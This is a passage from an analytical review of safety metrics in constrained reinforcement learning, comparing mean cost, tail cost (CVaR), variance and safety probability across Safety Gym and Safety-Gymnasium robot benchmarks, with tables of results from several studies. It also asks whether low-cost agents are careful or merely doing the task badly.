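Wagner and colleagues concluded that the looser budget made the agents much less safe without improving their rewards much on the easier tasks. Their figures only partly support the claim about rewards. In the Circle task, CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3 and C-TRPO's from 0.54 to 11, even though safe reward leaves out everything earned in unsafe episodes. In the swimming task, nearly every episode counts as zero, so we can't tell from safe reward whether rewards improved.

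The looser budget also narrowed SB-TRPO's lead. In the Goal task, C-TRPO with a budget of 15 had a safe reward of 1.2 and a safety probability of 66%, compared with 1.6 and 68% for SB-TRPO. Some older methods handle a zero budget badly. A Lagrangian method, for example, lowers its penalty only when the cost is under budget, which can't happen when the budget is zero. The main comparison is therefore a fair test of which method to use when no violation is acceptable, but weaker evidence of which method is better in general.

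Latyshev and colleagues lowered PPO-Lagrangian's cost budget from 25 to 2 and trained it for 5 million steps on each task.

| Task and robot | Reward, budget 25 | Reward, budget 2 | Cost, budget 25 | Cost, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1, Point | 14.5 | 8.5 | 19.7 | 13.5 |
| Goal 2, Point | 2.0 | 1.8 | 33.7 | 35.9 |
| Push 1, Point | 4.4 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 33.5 |
| Button 1, Point | 3.7 | 0.2 | 33.6 | 43.7 |
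| Goal 1, Car | 18.4 | 3.5 | 30.5 | 7.5 |
| Goal 1, Doggo | 0 | 0 | 21.8 | 0 |
| Goal 1, Ant | 5.1 | 0.2 | 23.6 | 0 |

Latyshev and colleagues wrote that the budget of 2 gave the worst results in both reward and safety. The table supports the claim about reward, which was lower in six tasks and zero under both budgets in the seventh. The result for safety is mixed. With the lower budget, the final cost rose in three tasks, each time by less than the variation between runs, and fell in four. The average final cost over all seven tasks fell from about 27 to 19.

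The agents met the stricter budget in only two of the seven tasks, those with the four-legged Doggo and Ant robots, and they earned almost no reward in either. In the other five, the final cost was between 7.5 and 43.7. The budget is only the limit the designer set, so a reader who wants to know what the agent does has to look at the cost it achieved.

The right budget for training also varies between tasks. Wagner and colleagues estimate that training needs a budget of around 17 in the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 in the Push task with the Point robot, and well below 1 in the speed and circle tasks. They object that a positive budget mixes up the safety requirement with a setting that helps the algorithm learn. The objection seems right for any budget chosen because training works well with it, but it doesn't apply to a budget based on the danger itself, such as a legal limit on radiation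 exposure.

### How far mean cost can stand in for avoidance

Mean cost is more useful for comparing methods than as a pass mark. On the Goal task with the Point robot, ranking Wagner and colleagues' eleven methods by mean cost gives almost the same order as ranking them by safety probability (rank correlation of about 0.97). More than 85% of episodes were free of violations for methods with a mean cost near 10, compared with 15% for the method with a mean cost of 110. A large difference in mean cost on this task is therefore a good sign that the robots differ in how often they touch something they shouldn't. However, both measures come from the same cost signal, so their agreement is no evidence that the signal is a good one.

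Videos of the robots provide a more independent check. Wagner and colleagues watched several agents in the Goal task with the Car robot and reported that SB-TRPO steered slowly around obstacles, while TRPO-Lagrangian got little done and didn't avoid hazards reliably. Yet TRPO-Lagrangian had a slightly lower mean cost (16 against 18) and more episodes without a violation. Wagner and colleagues designed one of the two methods, so their impressions need confirmation from people who don't know which agent they are watching. If they are right, the agent with the better safety score was worse at avoiding hazards and scored well partly because it did less.

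The strongest evidence of avoidance is a cost close to zero from an agent that also does its task well. Latyshev and colleagues' own method, SPOWL, chooses between its trained policy and a short plan based on predictions. In the Goal task at Level 1 with the Point robot, it earned a reward of 26.9, almost as much as the 27.5 of TD-MPC2, an agent that ignores cost. SPOWL's mean cost was 1.5, compared with 52.3 for TD-MPC2, so it must have reached nearly as many targets while spending about 97% less time in hazards. The layout changes in every episode, so SPOWL can't have memorised a safe route, and the result is hard to explain unless it detects the hazards and goes around them.

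A mean cost of 24 on the same task is harder to interpret. It is less than half the cost of an agent that ignores hazards, so it may well reflect some avoidance. But an agent with this mean cost could still enter a hazard in every episode, and a robot that did so would be a poor choice wherever one contact could injure someone.

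## Is an agent with steadier outcomes a safer one?

A robot's costs can be predictable because it drives through the same hazard in every episode, so predictability alone doesn't make a robot safe. But given two robots with the same average cost, many people would prefer the one whose costs vary less between episodes, and definitions of safety as risk aversion rest on a similar preference.

### Three kinds of spread

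Papers on safe reinforcement learning report, or try to reduce, three kinds of spread:

- the spread across training seeds, which is how much the average results differ when researchers train the same algorithm several times;
- the spread of return across the episodes of one finished policy;
- the spread of cost across the episodes of one finished policy.

The plus-or-minus figure in a results table is usually the spread across seeds. It helps readers judge whether an algorithm reliably produces safe policies, but not whether any one policy behaves the same way from episode to episode. Eckel and colleagues report policies that differed sharply between seeds but were each steady across episodes. On one level of their small test environment, WCSAC had a mean cost of 3.5 over three seeds, within the limit of 5. In some runs, the finished policy ignored the forbidden zone, and in the others it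 never entered the zone, so none of the policies had a cost near 3.5. Each policy's cost varied little between episodes, since the average over the costlier half of episodes was only 3.6.

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed separate measures for variation between training runs and variation between episodes of a fixed policy. For each, they measured the spread (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles) separately from the average of the worst outcomes. They applied these measures to task performance, not harm, and found that the algorithms with the best median performance weren't always the most reliable. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) makes the same separation.

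The spread of return shows how dependably an agent does its task. The spread of cost is closer to safety because it comes from unsafe events, but it doesn't depend on how high the costs are. On two levels of the same test environment, TRPO-Lagrangian went straight through the forbidden zone and had a mean cost of 9.00. The highest-cost half of its episodes also averaged 9.00, so its cost was perfectly steady even though it was nearly twice the limit.

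### Why low variance is not hazard avoidance

A small calculation shows the problem with variance of return. Suppose an agent's return is *r* in an episode in which it avoids a hazard and *r* − *k* in one in which it hits the hazard, and that it hits the hazard with probability *p*. Its mean return is *r* − *kp*. A clean episode is *kp* above the mean and a bad one is *k*(1 − *p*) below it, so the variance is

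(1 − *p*)(*kp*)² + *p*(*k*(1 − *p*))² = *k*²*p*(1 − *p*).

The variance is zero when *p*, the probability of hitting the hazard in an episode, is 0 or 1, so an agent that never hits the hazard and one that always does are equally steady. The variance is highest when *p* is one half, so an agent that hits the hazard in 90% of episodes could lower its variance by hitting it in all of them.

Variance of return rises with the probability of hitting a hazard under two conditions. The agent must hit the hazard in fewer than half its episodes, and hitting it must change the return, so that *k* isn't zero. A helicopter meets both conditions if it rarely crashes and loses many points when it does. A Safety Gym robot usually fails the second, because driving into a hazard circle doesn't lower its reward. The variance is the same whether the hazard lowers the return by *k* or is a shortcut that raises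 it by *k*.

Even when both conditions hold, the return may vary for other reasons, such as the distance between targets. If these add a variance of 25 and are independent of the hazard, an agent with *k* = 10 and *p* = 0.1 has a total variance of 25 + 9 = 34, and avoiding the hazard perfectly would only reduce it to 25.

### Averaging the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, looks only at the bad end of a distribution. For costs, CVaR at level *α* is the average over the costliest fraction *α* of episodes:

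CVaR_α = (1/*α*) ∫ *F*⁻¹(*u*) d*u*, with *u* running from 1 − *α* to 1,

where *F*⁻¹(*u*) is the cost that a share *u* of episodes stays at or below. With 100 test episodes and *α* = 0.1, it is simply the average of the ten highest costs. With *α* = 1, it is the mean cost.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists both variance and CVaR as risk-sensitive criteria. Variance goes up when an episode is unusually good or unusually bad, and it doesn't depend on the average. CVaR of cost, however, goes up only when the worst episodes get worse. In the table below, each hit lowers the return by 10 and adds 100 to the cost.

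| Chance of hitting the hazard | Variance of return | Mean cost | CVaR of cost, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 4.75 | 5 | 50 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 100 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 | 100 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 100 |

CVaR is much higher, as it should be, for the agent that always hits the hazard than for the one that never does. But it is the same for every agent that hits the hazard in at least 10% of episodes, because the worst tenth of their episodes are all alike. Mean cost does differ between these agents, so it is best to read the two measures together.

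The mean cost also limits CVaR. Because costs are never negative, the worst tenth of episodes can't account for more than the total cost, so CVaR at *α* = 0.1 can't exceed ten times the mean. A policy with a mean cost of 25 could therefore have a CVaR as high as 250, while a policy with a mean of 2.5 or less must have a CVaR of at most 25.

### How bad are the worst episodes of standard agents?

The 10% row of the table is an example from Tetteh and Fleming's *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026). Ninety episodes have no cost and ten have a cost of 100, so the mean is 10, well within the usual budget of 25, but the worst tenth averages four times the budget. They call a policy tail-safe if its worst-decile cost is at most 25. To test whether standard methods produce such policies, they trained five algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the Point robot and ran each finished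 policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout.

| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst-decile cost | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | SAC-Lag | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| Goal 1 | TRPO-Lag | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| Goal 1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| Goal 1 | PPO-Lag | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| Goal 1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
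| Goal 2 | TRPO-Lag | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| Goal 2 | SAC-Lag | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| Button 1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| Button 1 | TRPO-Lag | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

None of the nine combinations is tail-safe. On Goal 1, the only task with all five algorithms, CPO has by far the lowest mean cost but the second-highest worst-decile cost. The worst tenth of its episodes accounts for almost three quarters of its total cost. Ranking these agents by mean cost would therefore mislead anyone concerned mainly with disasters.

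However, the paper's title describes only one row of the table. CPO is the only algorithm with a mean within the budget, and it hardly does the task. The other eight combinations exceed the budget on average too, so they would already fail on the ordinary score. In a later experiment on Push 1, two more agents were within budget on average, with means of 20 and 8 and worst-decile costs of 204 and 76, but both had a return of about zero. So the paper shows clearly that an agent with a low mean can still have terrible episodes, but it has little evidence of this in navigation agents that do their task well.

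The high means may partly reflect how Tetteh and Fleming trained and tested the agents. They trained for 1 million steps, whereas Ray and colleagues used 10 million for the same robot. They also removed the randomness from each policy's action choices for testing, so the agents didn't behave quite as they had when they incurred costs in training.

### Trying to bring the tail under control

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stronger constraint on Goal 1 and, for two of them, on Button 1:

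- Feasibility gating estimates whether the agent can still avoid a violation from its current state. If so, the agent pursues reward, and otherwise it minimises the estimated violation. They made 13 training runs of this kind.
- Budget as state adds the unspent share of the budget to the agent's observations and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is gone (4 runs).
- A tail-driven Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty for cost according to the ten most recent training episodes, using either their CVaR or their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation (12 runs).
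- A per-state tail estimate predicts the distribution of future costs for each state and action, so that the agent can avoid the particular actions that risk a very high cost (9 runs).

All four methods failed. As they penalised cost more heavily, return fell towards zero, but the worst-decile cost stayed above about 130 on Goal 1 and often rose. On Button 1 it stayed between 200 and 420. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go to do its task, which would make it hard to penalise contact with hazards without also discouraging the task.

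That can't fully explain the failure on Goal 1, because an agent can be tail-safe there and still do the task well. Latyshev and colleagues' planning agent, SPOWL, had a return of 26.9 and a mean cost of 1.5 on this task with the same robot, so by the bound above, its worst-decile cost was at most 15. The failure probably comes from the methods or the short training.

The results were very different on four locomotion tasks, in which a simulated legged robot must keep below a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming built an agent called OQ-SAC, which penalises the predicted tail of cost and deliberately tries out promising actions during training. It was tail-safe on every seed in three of these tasks and on four of five seeds in the fourth, but it failed on all four navigation tasks they tried. Simpler versions, each lacking either the tail penalty or the deliberate exploration, were also tail-safe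 on the two locomotion tasks tested. Some ordinary Lagrangian agents were too when the researchers lowered the training budget from 25 to 10 or 5, although they tried this with only one seed. In locomotion, an agent can therefore control its worst episodes without a special method for the tail.

In locomotion, too, an agent can be steady but unsafe. PPO-Lagrangian on the HalfCheetah task had a mean cost of 548 and a worst-decile cost of 581. Its worst episodes were hardly worse than its average ones, and all of them were far over budget.

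Tetteh and Fleming attribute the contrast to how often a policy produces episodes that are both safe and high in return. OQ-SAC kept within budget in all 200 test episodes on HalfCheetah but in only 7% on Button 1. Part of this explanation is true by arithmetic, because a policy can't be tail-safe unless more than 90 of its 100 episodes are within budget. It doesn't explain why such episodes are so common in locomotion tasks. An agent controls its own speed directly, while a navigating robot has to detect hazards in a new layout each time. The successes in locomotion are therefore evidence about limiting speed and may not carry over to avoiding hazards. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the type of task from the way its costs arise.

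They tried to separate the two by changing the number of hazards on Goal 1. With one, four and eight hazards, OQ-SAC's return stayed near 27 while its worst-decile cost rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With sixteen, its return fell to 6.8 and its worst-decile cost reached 397. These results could mean that worst-decile cost is harder to control when there are more hazards, but an agent that paid little attention to hazards would also keep its return and hit more of them as their number grew. OQ-SAC's penalty was small in this test, and its return was about as high as that of an agent that ignores cost.

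The case with two hazards was an exception. Although 94% of its episodes were within budget, the worst-decile cost was 116, so the six episodes over budget must have averaged at least 177 each. These results all come from a single seed. The main comparisons mostly used three seeds, and each worst-decile figure averages only ten episodes per run, so the multiples of the budget are approximate. For example, OQ-SAC's figure of 204 on Push 1 had a standard deviation of 139 across seeds.

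### Agents trained to limit the tail

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, had already found an agent with a good average cost but very high costs in its worst episodes. They started from SAC-Lag, which predicts the expected future cost and penalises the agent when that cost is over budget. Their method, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), predicts a distribution of future costs and penalises its CVaR instead. They tested it on a navigation task with a fixed layout and a budget of 15, using three seeds and 100 test episodes per seed.

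| Method | Mean cost | Worst-decile cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, which ignores cost | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lag | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, limiting the worst 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, limiting the worst 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, limiting the worst 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lag meets the budget on average, but its worst-decile cost is two and a half times that of the agent that ignores hazards. Almost all of SAC-Lag's cost comes from a tenth of its episodes. Only the most cautious version of WCSAC has a worst-decile cost below 15, and it also has the lowest return of the five.

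The cautious agent, WCSAC, is no steadier than SAC-Lag relative to its average cost. Its costs are about ten times smaller but just as concentrated in the worst tenth of episodes. By this measure, the steadiest agent in the table is SAC, which takes the shortest route even when a hazard is in the way. WCSAC seems to be safer because it encounters hazards less.

WCSAC can only limit the tail if it estimates the tail correctly. The original version assumes that costs follow a bell curve, for which the CVaR at *α* = 0.1 is the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30, so this formula gives about 63, but the true value is 100. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) warned that the bell curve may underestimate cost, and added a version that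 learns the shape of the distribution from data. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that WCSAC also sets its penalty from its own estimate of the risk, so the penalty is too weak if that estimate is too low early in training.

Independent tests of WCSAC have been less favourable than the original one. Eckel and colleagues tested a version that limits cost in the worst half of episodes. Its mean costs on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks were 42 to 93, against a limit of 25. Tetteh and Fleming implemented the bell-curve version with a fixed penalty. It was tail-safe on two of four locomotion tasks and had a worst-decile cost of 180 on another.

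An agent that is averse to tail risk may also never discover the safe way to do its task. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a maze that has two routes to the goal. The short route passes a spot where an unseen guard is present in 10% of episodes. It costs 20 if the guard is there and 2 if not, or 3.8 on average. The long route always costs 4. An agent should take the short route if a limit of 5 applies to the mean cost, but the long route if the same limit applies to the worst 5% of episodes. Steadier cost does go with safety here, because the guard is usually absent and the long route has a low cost.

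WCSAC found the long route in 30% of training runs, and otherwise it could get stuck and take neither route. McCarthy and colleagues' method, ORAC, adds a separate exploration policy that favours actions that might have a high reward and a low tail cost. ORAC found the long route in 80% of runs.

McCarthy and colleagues also tested ORAC on a shortened version of Goal 1, with 400-step episodes, a budget of 10 and ten seeds. When ORAC limited cost in the worst quarter of episodes, its return was 32.8, compared with 35.1 for SAC-Lag. Mean cost fell from 15.5 to 3.9, and the average cost of the worst quarter fell from 31.0 to 10.0. This is further evidence that an agent can limit the cost of its bad episodes and still perform a navigation task. As with WCSAC, the mean fell at least as steeply as the worst-quarter average, so a stricter limit on the mean might have done as well, but they didn't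 test one.

ORAC's advantage over WCSAC on Safety-Gymnasium is less certain. On Button 1, ORAC reportedly met a limit of 10 on the worst half of episodes, at 9.6, while WCSAC exceeded it, at 11.9. The standard deviations across seeds were 3.5 for ORAC and 2.8 for WCSAC, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Risk-sensitive training without a measure of spread

The term "risk-sensitive" can also describe a method that has nothing to do with steadiness. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, define safety as never entering a hazardous state. Their risk-sensitive criterion is

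*λ* = lim (1/*n*) log P(the agent has stayed safe for *n* steps), as *n* grows.

If an agent has a 1% chance of entering a hazardous state at every step, *λ* is log 0.99, or about −0.01, and its chance of staying safe for 60 steps is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%. An agent that never enters a hazardous state has a *λ* of zero, the best possible value. An agent that is certain to enter one soon has a very low *λ*, however predictable it is.

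Lin and colleagues score the trained policies by the probability of a violation within 60 decisions. Their method's policies had a violation probability of zero, averaged over 100 seeds, in a small grid and in a simplified Car Goal task with a fixed layout. Two rival methods had high violation probabilities. This measure is much more direct evidence of hazard avoidance than a variance would be. But every agent had access to a "Shield" mode that blocks unsafe moves, so the result mainly shows that the method learned to use the shield. It doesn't establish whether the method could learn to steer around hazards without one.

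### Is tail cost a construct of its own?

One could argue that the average of the worst episodes measures something that mean cost does not, such as freedom from disasters, because it can reverse a ranking. SAC-Lag beats plain SAC on mean cost but does much worse on worst-decile cost, and someone choosing a robot for a hospital would want to know that.

Tail cost is better read as another measure of hazard avoidance. It uses the same cost signal as the mean, so it omits the same dangers. It also gradually becomes the mean as *α* increases from 0.1 to 1, with no obvious point where it starts to measure a different property. The choice of *α* changes how much weight the bad episodes get, and the right weight depends on the danger. Tail cost is a better measure than the mean if long stays in a hazard do disproportionate harm, but not if every step carries the same small risk. If a single contact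 with a hazard is unacceptable, the safety probability is better than both tail cost and the mean.

Tail cost is also an imperfect measure of avoidance, because very high costs usually come from long stays in a hazard, and a robot may stay because it can't get out. Early in training, Yang and colleagues' robot sometimes got stuck in the hazard before it reached the goal. In Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tests, too, the worst episodes accumulated violations over much of their length. A robot that rarely enters hazards but drives too badly to leave them can therefore have a higher tail cost than one that often drives through them quickly.

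## Can an agent score as safe because it does the task badly?

Bad driving raises a robot's cost if the robot can't get out of a hazard, but it also keeps the cost low by preventing the robot from reaching hazards in the first place. If many low costs arise this way, the safety score lacks discriminant validity with respect to task performance, because it partly measures how little the agent does.

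### The four-legged robot

The first results on Safety Gym, from 2019, already contained a clear case. Ray and colleagues trained PPO and TRPO, which ignore cost, and three methods that limit it: PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO. To average results over environments, they divided each one by what ordinary PPO achieved in the same environment. A normalised return of 0.5 therefore means half of PPO's return. For cost, they calculated a normalised violation,

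max(0, mean cost − 25) / (PPO's mean cost − 25),

which is 0 for an agent within budget and 1 for an agent that exceeds the budget by as much as PPO does. If PPO's mean cost were 125, for example, a violation of 0.02 would correspond to a mean cost of 27. The table shows the averages over the six environments for each robot.

| Robot | Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
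| Point | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.348 | 0.054 | 0.278 |
| Point | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 | 0.014 | 0.274 |
| Point | CPO | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.514 |
| Car | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.373 | 0.004 | 0.238 |
| Car | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.374 | 0.022 | 0.244 |
| Car | CPO | 0.794 | 0.361 | 0.545 |
| Doggo | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 0.021 | 0.218 |
| Doggo | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.277 |
| Doggo | CPO | 0.552 | 1.065 | 0.878 |

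PPO-Lagrangian's two safety figures, violation and cost rate, hardly differ between the robots. Doggo, the four-legged robot, has a violation between those of Point and Car and the lowest cost rate of the three. But its return is zero, while Point and Car get about a third of PPO's return. Someone who saw only the safety figures could not tell that Doggo had failed to learn its tasks, and might well pick it as the safest.

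Ordinary PPO and TRPO learned to walk Doggo to its targets in 100 million steps, ten times as many as the other two robots were given, so the robot itself wasn't the obstacle. Ray and colleagues took the lower returns of the constrained methods in general as a sign that reward and cost "trade off against each other meaningfully". They added that the constrained methods struggled to learn safe locomotion with Doggo, which seems the better explanation of a return of zero. A robot that can barely walk may stumble into hazards, which raises the penalty for cost, and then learn to avoid the penalty by going nowhere before it has learned to walk properly. Ji and colleagues similarly warn that a high initial penalty makes exploration safer but may interfere with the task.

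Ray and colleagues' ranking rule worsens this problem because it places every agent within the budget above every agent over it. A Doggo that stands still, with a return and cost of 0, would rank above one that earns a return of 30 by repeatedly reaching targets but exceeds the budget with a mean cost of 26. Among agents within the budget, one dominates another only if it does at least as well on both return and cost rate and better on one of them. A robot that has stood still since the start of training has a cost rate of 0, so no agent that ever touched a hazard can dominate it.

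A high rank under this rule is poor evidence that a robot is good at avoiding hazards, though putting a safety requirement first makes sense if the limit is real. Ray and colleagues offered the rule as one of several reasonable ones. They were more lenient when they compared averages, requiring only that the violation be within noise of zero.

Results for Doggo were no better in 2023. In Ji and colleagues' results for the Goal task at Level 2, PPO had a return of 42 and a cost of 123. Seven of the eight constrained methods had a cost of exactly zero and a return below 0.1. The eighth, CUP, had a return of 0.28 and a cost of 3.3. All eight stayed within the cost limit of 25. Ji and colleagues define the optimal policy for each task as the one with the highest reward within the cost limit, so CUP's policy counts as optimal among these methods, with less than 1% of PPO's return.

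### Driving less or driving more carefully

Most cases are less extreme than a return of zero. In the Goal task, the return mainly reflects progress towards targets, so it roughly measures how much useful driving the robot did. Dividing cost by return gives some indication of whether a robot steered around hazards or just drove less. The figures below come from Ji and colleagues' tests on the Goal task at Level 1, and the last column is calculated from them.

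| Robot | Method | Return | Mean cost | Cost per unit of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | PPO | 26.3 | 48.2 | 1.8 |
| Point | RCPO | 13.9 | 24.7 | 1.8 |
| Point | TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.0 | 22.9 | 1.2 |
| Car | PPO | 32.6 | 58.9 | 1.8 |
| Car | PPO-Lagrangian | 14.6 | 9.8 | 0.7 |
| Doggo | PPO | 43.1 | 57.1 | 1.3 |
| Doggo | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 17.3 | 2.2 |
| Doggo | CPO | 12.7 | 12.4 | 1.0 |

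RCPO, another method that penalises cost, meets the budget with the Point robot, but its cost is 49% lower than PPO's and its return is 47% lower. A robot that drove like PPO's for half of each episode and then stopped would get about the same result. TRPO-Lagrangian's Doggo also meets the budget, yet it incurs more cost per unit of progress than PPO's Doggo. By contrast, the cost of PPO-Lagrangian's Car fell by 83% and its return by only 55%, which suggests that it did avoid some hazards.

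The ratio is a crude measure because a careful detour adds distance without adding return, and a robot that wanders without reaching its target has a high ratio even if it touches few hazards. Each figure also comes from only ten evaluation runs across several seeds. Still, RCPO's result shows that an agent can go from exceeding the budget to staying within it with no sign of having become more careful.

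### Do safer agents earn less?

*SB-TRPO* allows a broader check because it reports results for eleven methods trained on the same tasks with a cost budget of zero. These figures are for the Goal task at Level 2 with the Point robot, ordered by safety probability.

| Method | Safety probability | Return | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | 88% | −2.5 | 8.7 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 | 9.3 |
| RCPO | 85% | 0.0 | 12 |
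| CPPO-PID | 81% | −2.3 | 17 |
| PCPO | 81% | −1.6 | 18 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.11 | 17 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 | 18 |
| P3O | 64% | 0.05 | 36 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 2.8 | 42 |
| FOCOPS | 34% | 6.5 | 88 |
| CUP | 15% | 7.2 | 110 |

The rank correlation between return and safety probability is −0.90, and −0.94 with the Car robot. A correlation of −1 would mean that one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. Campbell and Fiske would have seen correlations this strong between supposedly different traits as a serious warning.

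A strong negative correlation between return and safety ranking can't show whether robots rank as safe because they are careful or because they are incompetent, since both explanations predict it. A careful robot should earn somewhat less because going around hazards takes longer, so it reaches fewer targets in 1,000 steps. An incompetent robot should also earn less and meet fewer hazards. We therefore can't use Cronbach and Meehl's method to conclude from a correlation of −0.90 that about 81% of the variation in the safety ranking has nothing to do with hazard avoidance (0.90² = 0.81). That calculation requires avoidance to be independent of return by definition, and it isn't.

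The correlation between poor driving and high safety scores also depends on which agents are compared. Adding a few agents that drive well and avoid hazards would weaken the correlation without changing how the score works.

A robot that never moves has a return of 0, and it should also have a cost of 0 if it starts clear of the hazards. Four of the five methods with the highest safety probabilities had clearly negative returns and mean costs between 8.7 and 18. The motionless robot would beat all four on both measures, so their low returns can't have been necessary for their safety.

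A negative return in this task also means that, on average, the robot finished further from its target than it started. These robots may have learned to drive away from the clutter. Some of the movement may be accidental, because the policies add random variation to every action and the robots can't stand still. Wagner and colleagues describe the general danger as collapse into "trivially safe but task-ineffective regions".

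Without the five safest methods, the correlation among the remaining six is still −0.83. Six methods is a very small sample, but agents that drove away don't seem to be the whole explanation.

Negative returns also distort Wagner and colleagues' safe reward, which counts every episode with a violation as 0. This lowers the score of an agent that earns positive returns, but it raises C-TRPO's. C-TRPO's average return is −2.5, but its safe reward is −2.2, because the 12% of its episodes with violations count as 0 instead of as negative returns. It could therefore improve its safe reward by hitting more hazards. Wagner and colleagues knew that such agents need separate treatment, and they excluded methods with a negative safe reward when they marked the best safety probability for each task.

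### What could a safe agent have earned?

To separate a real trade-off from incompetence, one needs to know how much an agent could earn without doing anything unsafe. If *R*_free is the return of a good agent that ignores cost, *R*_safe is the best return possible without violations, and *R*_agent is what the tested agent earned, then

*R*_free − *R*_agent = (*R*_free − *R*_safe) + (*R*_safe − *R*_agent).

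The first bracket is what every safe agent has to give up to be safe, and the second is what the agent lost because it did the task badly.

Nobody knows *R*_safe exactly for these tasks, but the human runs in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) provide a useful reference point. Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 runs by a person at a keyboard on each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks and used them to train agents. The agents could observe the reward but not the cost, so they had to infer what to avoid from the recordings. Their method, SafeQIL, estimates how much a state resembles those in the recordings and limits the value it assigns to actions in unfamiliar states. They compared it with several other methods, including VICRL, which tries to infer the constraints, and SAC, which ignores them. Each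 entry in the table gives the return, then the cost.

| Task and robot | SAC | Person | SafeQIL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1, Point | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 |
| Circle 2, Point | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 |
| Button 1, Car | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 |
| Push 2, Car | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 |

On the Circle task, SAC-GAIL, which imitates the recordings, and a version of ICRL, which also infers constraints, each cut SAC's cost by 91%, to 34. They kept only 20% and 14% of SAC's return, scoring 12 and 8. SafeQIL cut the cost by 92%, to 29, and kept 46% of the return, scoring 27. By cost alone, the three methods are almost equally safe, but SafeQIL did the task more than twice as well as either of the others, as measured by return.

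If the person's return stands in for *R*_safe, ICRL's loss on this task divides into (58.8 − 24.3) + (24.3 − 8.2) = 34.5 + 16.1. At least 16 points of the loss had nothing to do with safety. The true figure is probably much higher, because a person with a keyboard is unlikely to be the best possible safe driver. In Ji and colleagues' tests on the same task, RCPO had a return of 83.4 with a mean cost of 7.4, while PPO's return was 54.4. RCPO observed the cost during training, so this isn't a fair comparison with ICRL, but it shows that an agent could stay almost entirely within the boundary and still get a higher return than SAC did.

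The Push task gives the clearest result. The person earned five times SAC's return and never incurred a cost, so SAC was worse at both pushing the box and avoiding danger, rather than trading one for the other. VICRL reduced SAC's cost by 77%, but its return of −9.1 suggests that it made little or no attempt to push the box. In the Button task, VICRL had the lowest cost of all the trained agents but a return of −14.1, while the person did the task well at no cost.

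These comparisons need some caution. The recordings were meant to show safe behaviour, so a cost of zero doesn't mean that people never make mistakes, and a person looking at a screen may see more than the robot's sensors detect. The results for the trained agents come from three seeds and vary a lot. ICRL's return of 8.2 on the Circle task, for example, has a standard deviation of 17.1. The person's modest return on the Goal task isn't the most a safe agent can earn, since Latyshev and colleagues' planning agent earned almost as much as SAC there with very little cost. Acting safely on this task must therefore reduce the return only slightly.

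### Speed limits

Because speed determines both reward and cost in the velocity tasks, some trade-off is certain before anyone trains an agent.

How much return an agent loses by staying safe depends on where the designers set the limit. If reward were proportional to speed and the limit were half the speed of an unconstrained robot, a perfect agent that obeyed the limit would lose half its return. Ji and colleagues' results look much like this. In four of their six velocity tasks, the robots trained with PPO exceeded the limit on 90% or more of the steps, so the limits must be well below the speeds that unconstrained robots reach. PPO-Lagrangian reduced cost by 98% and return by 45% on average. With the four-legged Ant, seven of the eight constrained methods achieved between 51% and 55% of PPO's return, presumably because their agents all ran just under the limit.

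This trade-off is real, but it reveals little about danger. Nothing happens in the simulation to a robot that exceeds the speed limit, and if the designers had set the limit 20% higher, the same robots could have run faster with the same safety score.

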